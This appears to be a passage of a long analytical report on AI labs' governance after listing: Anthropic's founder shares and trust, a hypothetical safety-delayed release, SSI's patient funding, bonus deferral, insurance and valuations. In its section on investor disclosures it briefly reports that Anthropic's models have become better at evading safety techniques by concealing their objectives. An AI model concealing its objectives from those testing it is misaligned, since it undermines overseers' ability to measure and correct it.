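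The founders hold their Class F share through a jointly owned company. Each also owns about 240 million Class A shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The founders' combined Class A shares are roughly a tenth of the company. If they all give away 80% of their shares as promised, they will own about 2% and still have 50.1% of the votes, however many new shares Anthropic issues. The gap between their votes and their ownership would then be far wider than Zuckerberg's at Meta. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), which examined the contracts filed with the prospectus, reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, also controls the votes of shares belonging to two charities, under agreements the charities can't revoke.

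Public shareholders could gain some influence if the founders disagree. When no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote, their company must divide its votes in the same proportions as the Class A shareholders did. The special share disappears once that company has had fewer than three of the seven founders in it for 90 days.

Anthropic also plans to split its board later into three groups serving three-year terms, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL. Investors could then replace only some of the directors in any one year, which would slow a hostile takeover. The trust would still choose a majority of the board.

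### What the trust can do

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has up to five trustees, who hold no shares in Anthropic. When Anthropic first described the trust, it said the trustees would initially choose some of the company's directors and eventually a majority. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined in October. One seat was empty when Anthropic filed its prospectus. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the listing to put more pressure on this arrangement.

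Anthropic lists AI safety among the trustees' fields of expertise, but none of these four is best known for work in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not like an AI safety body. Trustees don't have to run safety tests themselves, but they need to know whom to believe when managers and safety researchers disagree about a test.

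The trust has no authority over Anthropic's strategy or daily management, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. Its influence comes mainly from choosing directors and giving advice. The trust has four of the seven board seats, but one of the four has additional approval requirements, according to Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*. If that approval has to come from outside the trust, the trustees can freely fill only three seats, which is less than a majority.

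A vacancy can have the same effect. In early October the trust had filled only three of its four board seats, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong (loops, 2026). That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, including Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. The charter then in force let the chief executive break ties.

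Because the trust controls most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some of the usual rules. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that nominates directors, which would normally consist of independent directors. The board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, both of whom the trust chose.

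### Who can end the trust, and who can enforce it

Before the listing, investors had a way to get rid of the trust. Its designers wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that a large enough majority of shareholders, with the threshold rising over time, could change the trust's powers. They intended this as a failsafe against bad trustees. Fortune (June 2026) described a paper by Fried and Reiter of Harvard that judged Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's, mainly because a large enough majority of Anthropic's investors could end the trust.

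The rules have since given the founders more of that power. According to NPR, dissolving the trust now requires approval from all seven founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the staff support them, presumably through their Class E shares. Employees who join a rival lose those shares.

This protects better against short-termism. A fund that wants a quick profit can't buy enough shares to abolish the trust, and a single founder who disagrees with the other six can save it. However, Tallarita expects that the founders and staff could ally against the trustees, and they are also the people the trust may need to restrain.

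It is hard for outsiders to enforce the trust's terms. Sharma explains that an investor or group must have held at least 10% of the relevant voting power for a year before suing, and must keep it throughout the case. The founders' special share and any shares owned by trustees don't count towards the total. Even if a third of Anthropic's ordinary shares had no votes, a 10% holding would have cost about $100 billion at the listing price, more than the public spent in the whole offering. The trustees, the company and the founders' company can each enforce the terms without meeting this threshold.

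Delaware law also lets investors who together own at least $2 million of shares in a listed public benefit corporation sue its directors for failing to balance profit against the company's public purpose. People who own no shares can't sue on that ground, even though they would bear most of the harm from an AI catastrophe.

Investors had little time to study any of this. Four days before the filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, still described the trust's terms as undisclosed. Anthropic published the agreement on 26 October, just over three weeks before it sold shares.

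### A release that would miss the quarter

Suppose Anthropic has finished a new model and promised it to customers, but its safety researchers want three more months to test it. Waiting would push the model's revenue into the next quarter.

Managers make the first decision about a release. Before each one, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team looks for abilities that could help cyberattackers, and its findings can lead the company to delay a model, restrict access to it or withhold it. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for severe risks, Dario Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead. Amodei also has to explain any missed target to investors.

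The trustees do have a direct say when competition is the excuse for a release. Amodei might argue that the release would add little danger because rivals already offer models that are just as risky. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on that argument, Sharma writes, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the risk report. The trustees have no such say when managers decide that the tests done so far are enough, which is the more likely excuse when the quarter's revenue is at stake.

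The board supervises Amodei and can replace him, so it could still step in, but only if it heard about the disagreement. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen any explicit requirement to leave such decisions to the board. Frazier also called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts" on their character, and noted that the founders had helped select the first ones.

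If the board sided with Amodei, the trustees could replace the directors they had chosen, though the launch might happen first. If the new directors then dismissed Amodei, Anthropic would be in much the same position as OpenAI in November 2023. The founders could legally abolish the trust if all seven agreed, and staff could threaten to leave.

The structure is strongest when Amodei wants the delay and investors don't, because they can't buy enough votes to elect a different board or pass a proposal.

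### What the delay would cost

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). If the new model would raise revenue by 10%, a three-month delay would cost about $1.7 billion. Anthropic could easily afford that. Mowshowitz calculates that it had $131 billion on hand before the listing, and the share sales then added most of another $107 billion.

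Anthropic would still have to pay its bills during the delay. Mowshowitz puts its commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion, about 12 times its annualised revenue, which is similar to OpenAI's ratio. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. Anthropic blacked out those targets in the published contract, so outsiders can't tell whether one slow quarter would put any of that money at risk.

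The effect on the share price depends mostly on what investors think the delay means. At $1.5 trillion, they were valuing Anthropic at about 22 times its annualised revenue:

- If they believe that the model is sound and will arrive three months late, they lose one quarter of extra revenue. That is $1.7 billion, or about 0.1% of the company's value.
- If they suspect that the model has a serious flaw and the extra revenue will never come, they lose $6.8 billion a year. At 22 times revenue, the company's value falls by $150 billion, or 10%.

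This is the information gap behind Stein's model, on a much larger scale. Anthropic could reduce the damage by explaining the delay, if investors believed the explanation. One real figure for comparison is Mowshowitz's estimate from prediction markets, where people bet on future events, that news of slower growth in the third quarter lowered Anthropic's expected value by about 4%, although traders already knew that the company had been through a difficult period.

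A 10% fall would cost Anthropic's staff about $23 billion in total, or more than $4 million each on average. A founder would lose about $2 billion, most of it promised to charity. Staff can first sell some of their shares after certain earnings reports, so a fall just before one of those reports would hurt them more. If the model turned out to be fine, the share price should recover, but anyone who had sold in the meantime would have lost money for good.

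So the pressure can reach the people deciding on the release even though outside shareholders can't outvote them. Tallarita told NPR that the share price would react to safety decisions that hurt profits, which would give investors a reason to press the company. Sarah Kreps's worry about how sudden wealth affects the staff matters more because the staff also vote.

Sharma wants boards to plan for a possible delay before each launch. The finance chief would work out how a 90-day delay would affect cash, contracts, forecasts and staff pay, and the board would decide in advance who can order a pause and who can override it. Anyone who overrode a pause would have to record the reasons before the release. Such a rule would be useful at Anthropic, which has plenty of money but where it is unclear who would insist on spending it on safety.

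### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic discloses to investors in its prospectus that its public purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit, and that its safety assessments may delay or prevent releases.

Anthropic goes much further than most companies in describing what could go wrong. According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), about 94 of the S-1's roughly 300 pages cover threats to the business, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from AI itself. Anthropic reports that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, and that this may reduce its ability to measure their behaviour.

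It also warns that the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophic AI accident. Anthropic is in effect telling investors that no insurer could charge it the full price of its worst risk. In the study of workplace injuries, managers took more care where accidents had more effect on their company's insurance premiums.

Mowshowitz is less impressed. He thinks Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly, treats controlling AI models mostly as an ordinary business matter, and plays down how much it would pay for safety. He and Nolan could both be right. A company about to sell shares has a legal reason to disclose every danger, since investors may sue over any it leaves out, and a commercial reason to sound as normal as possible.

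In September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for AI companies to "pace" the development of their most advanced models. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. Anthropic also tells investors that it will lose to competitors unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI.

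On the morning of the listing, Amodei made what sounded like an unconditional promise that Anthropic would pace both the training and the release of its models, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they were safe and would remain under human control. He added, "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure."

The two positions are compatible if he meant that Anthropic will hold back a particular model it considers unsafe, while still developing new ones as fast as its rivals do. They conflict if safety requires everyone to slow down and its rivals refuse. In that case the prospectus is probably the better guide to what Anthropic will do, because the company can be sued over false statements in it, while nobody could easily enforce a speech. Anthropic's stated reason for not slowing down alone is competition, which shareholders with a 50-year horizon might accept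 as readily as day traders would.

### How strong is the protection?

The best argument for the structure is that it removes the usual ways of punishing a patient manager. Investors can't vote Amodei out or sell the company to a higher bidder, and most of the board answers to people who gain nothing from a higher share price. The listing also brought in enough cash to pay for a long pause. Amodei made this argument himself, saying that a stronger financial position would only strengthen Anthropic's resolve to do the right thing.

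Investors seem willing to accept such terms. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Shares in technology companies of this kind have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, but this may be because the most promising companies find it easiest to insist on unequal votes.

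But Anthropic's safeguards mostly concern who appoints directors, and require very little of the directors once appointed. Like OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general, they don't reserve any resources for slow safety research. OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release directly, a power Anthropic's trustees lack.

Much therefore depends on the people involved. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls Anthropic's safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, and anyone who believes that has a strong personal reason to be careful, whatever the shareholders want. The founders' control lets them stay cautious for as long as they want to, but it would also let them rush.

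### What going public does to research

Shai Bernstein's *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015) offers the best evidence on how a listing changes a company's research. It compares American companies that filed to list and went ahead with companies that filed and then withdrew. Companies are more likely to withdraw if the Nasdaq index falls in the weeks after they file, a fall that has little to do with the quality of their research. Comparing a company before and after it lists would be misleading, because companies may choose to list just after a breakthrough.

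The companies that listed produced about as many patents as before, but later patents cited the new ones roughly 40% less, a sign that the work was less important. Many of their best inventors left, and those who stayed became less productive. The companies kept innovating by hiring new inventors and buying more technology from outside, but they did less of the most original work themselves.

Bernstein found a smaller decline where the chief executive also chaired the board and was therefore harder to dismiss. That supports Anthropic's decision to protect its managers from shareholders. The loss of inventors is more worrying, because special voting shares don't stop newly rich researchers from leaving. If experienced safety researchers left, Anthropic couldn't easily buy their knowledge of its unreleased models elsewhere.

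Most of the companies in the study were far smaller than Anthropic and listed decades ago. Patents are also a poor measure of safety research, because labs often publish it or keep it secret instead of patenting it. Anthropic had also raised very large sums privately, so its managers had already dealt with demanding investors.

### The first weeks

Anthropic was briefly worth more than $2 trillion on its first day of trading (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). Within five days the shares had fallen 27% below their opening price, much more than the 10% fall in the example above. Managers who can ignore swings of this size could presumably tolerate the cost of a delay.

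By early December 2026 Anthropic had not published any results as a listed company. Its latest figures covered the third quarter, and it had added them to the prospectus in early November. Revenue had grown by 45% in three months, more slowly than before, and the company had returned to an operating loss. Investors still bought the shares at a price above the expected range.

Anthropic's first results after the listing will cover all of 2026, and many insiders will be able to sell more shares soon after they come out. Holding back a finished model in the weeks before that report would cost the people who made that decision real money, so it would be much stronger evidence of patience than anything in the prospectus.

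## Safe Superintelligence and other designs for patient capital

A month after leaving OpenAI in May 2024, Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Levy, also from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, who had worked on AI at Apple. They planned to build one product, a safe superintelligence, and sell nothing before it was ready. In its founding statement, SSI promised that its business model would keep safety work "insulated from short-term commercial pressures".

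Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is the most direct attempt by an AI lab to run on patient capital, meaning money from funders who accept a late or uncertain return and can't easily withdraw or press for quick results. It has raised money with little trouble, but outsiders can't tell whether the money has improved safety. Other industries have tried different ways to get investors and managers to think longer term, and there is better evidence that some of these work.

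### A lab with nothing to sell

SSI's first funding round was all cash, according to Axios' *Ilya Sutskever's AI startup raises more than $1 billion* (2024). Fortune (2025) reported that the company's valuation jumped a few months later. Press reports collected in 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026) give the size of the later rounds.

| Date | Amount | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Just over $1 billion | $5 billion |
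| Spring 2025 | About $2 billion | $30–32 billion |
| July 2026 | About $5 billion, from Nvidia | Not published |

Gross said in 2024 that SSI wanted investors who would let it spend "a couple of years" on research before going to market (Business Day, 2024). That is a short wait for a venture fund that lasts ten years.

In the first half of 2025, Meta tried to buy SSI and Sutskever refused, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe Superintelligence*. Gross then left for Meta. Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that Gross had gained "a lot of near-term liquidity" by leaving, and that nobody else from SSI had joined Meta. So patient investors don't stop a founder from taking an early payout elsewhere.

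In the same interview, Patel asked whether SSI still meant to go straight to superintelligence. "Maybe," Sutskever replied. He still liked being out of the "rat race", but said the plan might change because superintelligence could take a long time and because people need to see powerful AI in use to understand it. Patel added that aircraft and the Linux operating system became safer largely because people used them, found faults and fixed them. If that holds for AI, a lab that avoids pressure to rush by releasing nothing for years will also miss many of its own mistakes.

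Nvidia invested in Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in July 2026. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, reports that SSI expected to have ten times as much computing power within a year because its research was now "worth scaling". A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported, without naming a source, that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product. One investor, Gavin Baker, said a first model was days away, but by 14 November SSI had still released no model, product or paper, according to FutureSearch's *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026).

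### Why SSI's investors are willing to wait

Outsiders know very little about SSI. Estimates of how much it has raised differ. The data company PitchBook counted $7 billion before Nvidia's investment, while FutureSearch puts the total at about $8 billion several months after it. When SSI launched, it didn't explain how investors would earn a return or whether it would cap their profits (Hetzner, 2024). It has published no safety budget, and such a figure might not mean much because SSI says it works on safety and capabilities "in tandem".

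NVIDIA (2026) says it got "rare access" to SSI's secret research before investing, which is a sensible way to close the information gap that Froot and colleagues blame for short-termism. But Nvidia also sells the chips that SSI needs, and Globes expects those purchases to repay the investment, in which case Nvidia doesn't have to be patient.

The other investors are probably waiting for an enormous payoff. Sutskever expects AI that learns as well as a person to take 5 to 20 years. If investors want the 31% a year that venture capitalists typically require, a company worth $32 billion has to be worth about $120 billion after five years and $7 trillion after twenty, not counting new investment. If they were content with 10% a year, it would have to be worth only about $215 billion after twenty years. The valuation has already risen sixfold since the first investors bought in, so they could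 also profit by selling to a more optimistic buyer without waiting for superintelligence.

SSI's lack of sales may help protect it from short-term pressure. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Second Interview With Ilya Sutskever*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, jokes that investors can't judge a lab's revenue as long as it has none. This resembles Stein's point that managers of start-ups gain little by inflating today's earnings. This protection would weaken once SSI had a product. Using ten times as much computing power may also force the company to raise more money sooner.

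SSI's founders planned to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead, so the company is still competing to build superintelligence even though it is not competing to sell products.

### Bonuses that managers can lose

Before the 2008 financial crisis, bankers could collect bonuses on deals that went bad years later. Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers both failed in 2008. In *The Wages of Failure*, Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) calculated that the top five executives at Bear Stearns took out about $1.4 billion in bonuses and share sales between 2000 and 2008, and those at Lehman about $1 billion.

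Regulators responded by making banks hold back part of senior staff's bonuses, usually for at least three years, and cancel or reclaim them if things went wrong. Britain went furthest, making its most senior bankers wait up to seven years and letting banks reclaim bonuses for up to ten years. In 2025 it cut the wait to four years to help banks compete for staff.

The evidence that deferring bankers' pay makes banks safer is mixed. Bennett, Güntay and Unal (2015), in *Inside Debt, Bank Default Risk, and Performance During the Crisis*, found that banks did better in the crisis when their chief executives had held more in pensions and deferred pay, relative to shares, in 2006. But this may be because cautious executives prefer to be paid that way. Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2022) show in *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* that very strict deferral rules can backfire. Managers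 value delayed pay less, so rewarding careful work costs the bank more, and the bank may settle for less of it.

Suppose an AI lab used this scheme for a manager who expects a $10 million bonus, or $10.5 million if a new model goes on sale before its safety tests are finished. The lab holds the bonus back for five years and cancels it if a defined safety failure occurs, such as a model breaking into another company's systems. The chance of such a failure within five years is 10% if the model is released early and 2% if the tests are finished first. The table shows the average payout in this case and in some less favorable ones.

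| Terms of the bonus and type of failure | Rush | Finish the tests | Better for the manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid at once | $10.5 million | $10 million | Rush |
| Held back; failure shows within five years | $9.45 million | $9.8 million | Finish the tests |
| Held back; half of failures go unnoticed | $9.98 million | $9.9 million | Rush |
| Held back; failure shows after eight years | $10.5 million | $10 million | Rush |
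| Held back; chance of failure is 1%, or 0.2% after testing | $10.4 million | $9.98 million | Rush |

Delaying the bonus works because the reward for rushing then arrives as late as the penalty, so even a very impatient manager discounts both equally. But at a personal discount rate of 15%, $10 million in five years is worth only about $5 million today, so the manager will probably demand a bigger bonus.

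Unlike a bonus paid in shares, this one can also penalise harm to outsiders, because the lab can count such harm as a failure. It therefore partly remedies externalities as well as short horizons.

If half the failures go unnoticed, rushing becomes profitable again, and a manager with money at stake has a reason to hide them, so someone else would have to investigate incidents. The scheme also doesn't address harm that appears after the payout, unless the lab can reclaim money that the manager may have spent. For the rare disaster in the last row, the manager would need to have more than $60 million at stake. If the disaster killed everyone, the manager would die too, so the threat of losing the bonus would add nothing to the wish to stay alive.

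Listed American companies already have to reclaim some executives' bonuses, but only those based on financial results that the company later has to correct, so releasing a dangerous model would not by itself require repayment.

### Rewarding shareholders who stay

France tries to lengthen investors' horizons through voting rights. A 2014 law gives shareholders in listed companies two votes per share once they have held the shares in registered form for two years, unless the company opts out. A fund that buys shares to force a quick sale therefore has fewer votes per share than a long-term registered shareholder.

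Many French companies did opt out. In 2015 the French state temporarily raised its stake in Renault from 15% to almost 20% to stop the company from opting out and to keep its own double votes. The state is a long-term shareholder, but it also has to consider factories and jobs. Holding shares for a long time shows that an owner is staying, but it is little evidence of what they want. At an AI lab, the extra votes would go mostly to founders and early backers, who already have control at Anthropic and Meta.

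The Long-Term Stock Exchange, conceived by the entrepreneur Eric Ries, opened in 2020. Companies that list there must publish policies on matters such as long-term strategy and how executives' pay supports it. Ries originally wanted long-term shareholders to have extra votes, but the exchange opened without that rule. In 2025 it campaigned against compulsory quarterly reports.

Only a handful of companies have joined, and they have kept their listings elsewhere. Twilio, a communications software company, was one of the first to join, in 2021. Its founder's extra votes expired in 2023, activist investors demanded changes, and the founder stepped down as chief executive in January 2024. This is only one company, but the published policies evidently gave Twilio's managers much less protection than the votes had.

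### Capped profits and owners that never sell

OpenAI's original profit caps discouraged reckless bets but penalised waiting, because the maximum return was the same however long investors waited. A cap set as a yearly rate would avoid this problem. At 15% a year, investors could receive up to about 4 times their money after ten years and 16 times after twenty.

The main difficulty is raising enough money. Britain has had community interest companies since 2005, and those with shareholders can generally pay out no more than 35% of their profits as dividends. Most of these companies have chosen a legal form without shareholders, and few are large. A lab that needs tens of billions of dollars would have to offer investors a generous cap on returns, and they could demand that the lab remove it in a later funding round.

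Foundation ownership has a much better record with large companies. In Denmark, charitable foundations control the brewer Carlsberg, the shipping group Maersk and the drug company Novo Nordisk. A founder typically gives the foundation a controlling stake that it can't easily sell, and the foundation spends the dividends on research or other good causes. It is under no pressure to sell the stake to close a fund or give heirs cash.

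*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen, Børsting and Kuhn, 2018) found that foundation-owned companies borrow less, replace their managers less often and survive longer than others. Founders may be more likely to give foundations companies that are already sturdy, which would explain part of this. Replacing managers less often can also mean keeping poor ones.

Competition can hurry even an owner that never plans to sell, as it did at Novo Nordisk. The foundation that controls the company has about 28% of the shares and 77% of the votes. In 2025 Novo Nordisk was losing ground to Eli Lilly in weight-loss drugs, and the foundation wanted faster changes to the board than the directors did. The chair and six other directors left, and the foundation's own chair took over as the company's chair.

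OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust borrow parts of the Danish model of foundation ownership, but neither holds a majority of its company's shares. A Danish foundation usually depends on its company for income, which it loses if the company fails. Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company, so they are freer to accept a loss for the sake of safety.

### Paying for the research directly

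Governments and charities can also fund slow safety research without changing anyone's time horizon. The best evidence for patient funding comes from biology. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished ones on ordinary government grants. The institute funds people rather than projects, for five years at a time, and tolerates early failure. Its scientists produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate and explored more new topics. These results may reflect the institute's skill at spotting talent, although the researchers tried to allow for that.

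Outside funding for AI safety research is small so far. Britain's AI Security Institute launched its Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping AI under human control, with £15 million in July 2025. Meta spent about that much on equipment every 75 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Outside researchers would still depend on the labs for access to unreleased models, and a lab might cut its own research if someone else paid for similar work.

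### Compulsory insurance

Insurance can make a possible disaster cost money today. Suppose a lab has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that does $10 billion of harm to other people, and would have to pay for that harm. An insurer would charge at least $100 million a year for coverage. If $30 million of safety work halves the risk, the lab saves $50 million when it renews the policy. A manager who plans to leave in two years would approve the work, even though there is a 98% chance that no accident would happen before then.

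This works only if the insurer can assess the safety work. An insurer can ask to inspect a lab in confidence, which shareholders can't easily do. Investors could then use the premium as a measure of danger.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurance makes companies more careful. It can also make them less careful, since a company that no longer pays for its accidents has less reason to prevent them. Insurers can counter this by charging riskier customers more, making customers pay part of each loss, monitoring them or refusing to cover them. But some insurers underprice risks to win business, or require little more than completed checklists.

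Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, studied an American state that stopped using a public fund to pay for leaks from underground fuel tanks, so owners had to buy private insurance. Premiums depended on the condition of the tanks, and costly leaks fell by more than 20%.

AI disasters would be much harder to price than leaking tanks. Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophic accidents that harm people other than customers, because the market already punishes a lab whose product fails its customers. The pursuit of short-term profit is one of the problems he thinks insurers can correct. For AI, he also stresses the race for market share, research that benefits rivals, and overconfident founders.

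Trout doubts that a suitable market will develop by itself. He would require labs to insure against catastrophes, preferably through one specialised insurer that they own together. Each lab would then share the cost of the others' accidents and so have a reason to want them to be careful. A lab couldn't meet the requirement through an insurer it alone owned. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which could gain from such a law but didn't fund the research.

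Ordinary insurance is better suited to rare harms than to distant ones. A policy usually lasts a year, and the insurer charges for what might go wrong in that year. Research that would prevent an accident in 2046 doesn't lower the premium for 2027. To bring the cost of that accident forward, a lab would have to buy cover for a model's whole lifetime when releasing the model. Similarly, American coal companies must guarantee the cost of restoring the land before they start mining. Some states accepted large companies' own promises to pay, and several of those companies went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016.

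Insurance is also limited by the size of the losses it can cover. If a lab has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm, the expected harm is $1 billion a year. An insurer that covers only the first $10 billion would charge about $10 million for that risk, or 1% of the expected harm. The nuclear industry has the same problem. American reactor operators buy about $500 million of cover for each site and share the cost of larger accidents up to roughly $16 billion, where the law caps their liability.

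Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed a way to charge labs in advance for some of the harm from catastrophes too large for anyone to pay for. When an AI system causes a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts would add punitive damages to reflect that harm. Labs would then face a large bill while they still had the money to pay it. Judges would have to decide how close each accident had come to catastrophe, and a lab whose first serious accident was the catastrophe would have paid nothing in advance.

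## What very high AI valuations say about investors' horizons

In November 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion and OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, although both companies were losing money. To justify those prices, investors must be counting on enormous profits many years away, so it seems strange to call them short-termist.

Suppose investors require 12% a year from a company that pays no dividends. The whole return has to come from a rising share price:

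value needed after t years = value today × 1.12^t

A company worth $1 trillion today must then be worth about $3.1 trillion in ten years. The same calculation gives the figures below for the two labs.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation, November 2026 | $1.5 trillion | $1.25 trillion |
| Annualised revenue | About $68 billion | About $50 billion |
| Operating result, third quarter | Loss | Loss of $10.9 billion (adjusted) |
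| Value needed in two years | $1.9 trillion | $1.6 trillion |
| Value needed in ten years | $4.7 trillion | $3.9 trillion |

Apple, the most valuable company in the world, was worth $5.1 trillion when Anthropic listed, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). So Anthropic's buyers need it to be worth almost as much by 2036 as Apple is now. Anthropic has no present profits to support its valuation. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports a net loss of $80.7 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion.

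Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic*, a note for the data company PitchBook, estimated how much Anthropic would have to earn to justify its June valuation of $965 billion. Assuming a 12% required return and 3% long-run growth, Anthropic would need $120 billion to $135 billion of free cash flow (cash left after running costs, taxes and equipment) in 2030, and revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion to produce it. Scaling these figures up to a valuation of $1.5 trillion gives roughly $540 billion to $700 billion of revenue, eight to ten times the present level.

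Nearly all the value in this calculation comes from 2030 or later. If the cash grows by 3% a year from then on, about half of the value comes from 2038 or later and almost a fifth from 2050 or later. Under these assumptions, someone who buys Anthropic at $1.5 trillion is paying about $750 billion for profits at least 12 years away.

That buyer ought to care about distant disasters too. A 1% chance each year of an accident that destroys the company has the same effect as adding a percentage point to the discount rate, and lowers the company's value by about a tenth. Even if the danger began only in 2038, removing it would be worth about $75 billion to shareholders. No lab is known to spend anything close to that on safety. If investors are as patient as the price implies, they must have some other reason for not demanding such spending. They may think the danger is much smaller, doubt that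 money can reduce it, or expect a rival to cause the same disaster anyway.

### Patience or optimism?

A share price depends on both investors' forecasts and their discount rate, so neither can be inferred from the price alone. An investor who demanded a return of 20% a year would also pay $965 billion for Anthropic, but only if they expected about $340 billion of free cash flow in 2030. A high price can therefore come from impatient investors with high forecasts or patient investors with lower ones. Still, even at a 20% discount rate, more than a quarter of the value comes from cash flow in 2038 or later, so the impatient investor is also looking well beyond the next quarter.

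*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) argues that if an AI share looks too expensive, the market may have mispriced it, or the analyst's model may have left out growth opportunities or misjudged the risk.

Some investors may also be buying AI shares as insurance. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, considers a sudden leap in AI that makes the economy much richer but takes away much of the typical household's income. AI shares would do well when the household needed money, so people would pay extra for them. In one version, the economy grows by half overnight while the household's spending falls by a quarter. A 1% chance of this is enough to make AI shares about twice as expensive, relative to their dividends, as other shares.

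AI agents wrote most of the paper to Chen's specification, and Chen warns that one proposition, about when households would block AI development, is wrong as stated. The pricing argument doesn't depend on that proposition. If Chen is right, part of the high price of AI shares reflects fear of losing a job, and that part is weak evidence of how long investors are willing to wait for profits.

### Buying in order to sell

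An investor who wants to earn 12% a year and plans to hold a $1 trillion company for two years needs it to be worth only about $1.25 trillion when they sell. Later owners are the ones who need it to reach $3.1 trillion in ten years. In the standard theory, short holding periods don't change the price, because the next buyer will also look ahead and pay accordingly. But if each buyer is mainly guessing what the next one will pay, a company can be valued at $1 trillion even though its investors plan only two years ahead.

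Anthropic's first day of trading gives some reason to doubt that very high valuations reflect long horizons. The company's value fell from just over $2 trillion at the opening to about $1.75 trillion at the close, and news about its prospects in the 2040s is unlikely to have caused the fall. The offering also covered only 980 million shares, about 5% of the company, so a fairly small group of enthusiasts could set the price for all of it.

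However, distant profits make a share price volatile even when all investors are looking far ahead. In Rolfes's calculation, lowering the long-run growth forecast from 3% to 2% reduces the company's value by about a tenth. Nobody knows Anthropic's growth rate in 2045 to within a percentage point, so long-term investors could easily disagree about its value by hundreds of billions of dollars. The price swings are therefore compatible with either short or long investor horizons.

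Heavy construction doesn't show that investors have long horizons either. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) describes an economy in which temporary optimism raises share prices and so encourages investment. If the optimism ends early, the economy falls back to where it started. If it lasts until companies have built enough, a later correction lowers share prices but leaves the buildings and machines in place. Temporary optimism could therefore lead companies to build data centres that last for decades.

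### Shareholders can lose only their stake

Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion can rush a new AI product. If all goes well, the company will be worth $1.6 trillion. But rushing also adds a 3% chance of an accident in 2045 that destroys the company and does $30 trillion of damage to everyone else. An investor who doesn't discount the future at all would still approve, because the company's expected value would rise to about $1.55 trillion (97% of $1.6 trillion). The expected damage to other people is $900 billion.

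Courts can't fully correct this, because even if they ordered the lab to pay for the whole $30 trillion, they could collect only what the company owned, and shareholders wouldn't owe the rest. Shareholders' possible gains have no such limit, so a long horizon can make the gamble more attractive to them because they count more years of profit.

This is the best reply to the valuation argument, but it makes an externality, rather than short-termism, the cause of too little spending on AI safety. A critic who relies on it accepts that the investors are looking far ahead.

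### How a high price adds pressure

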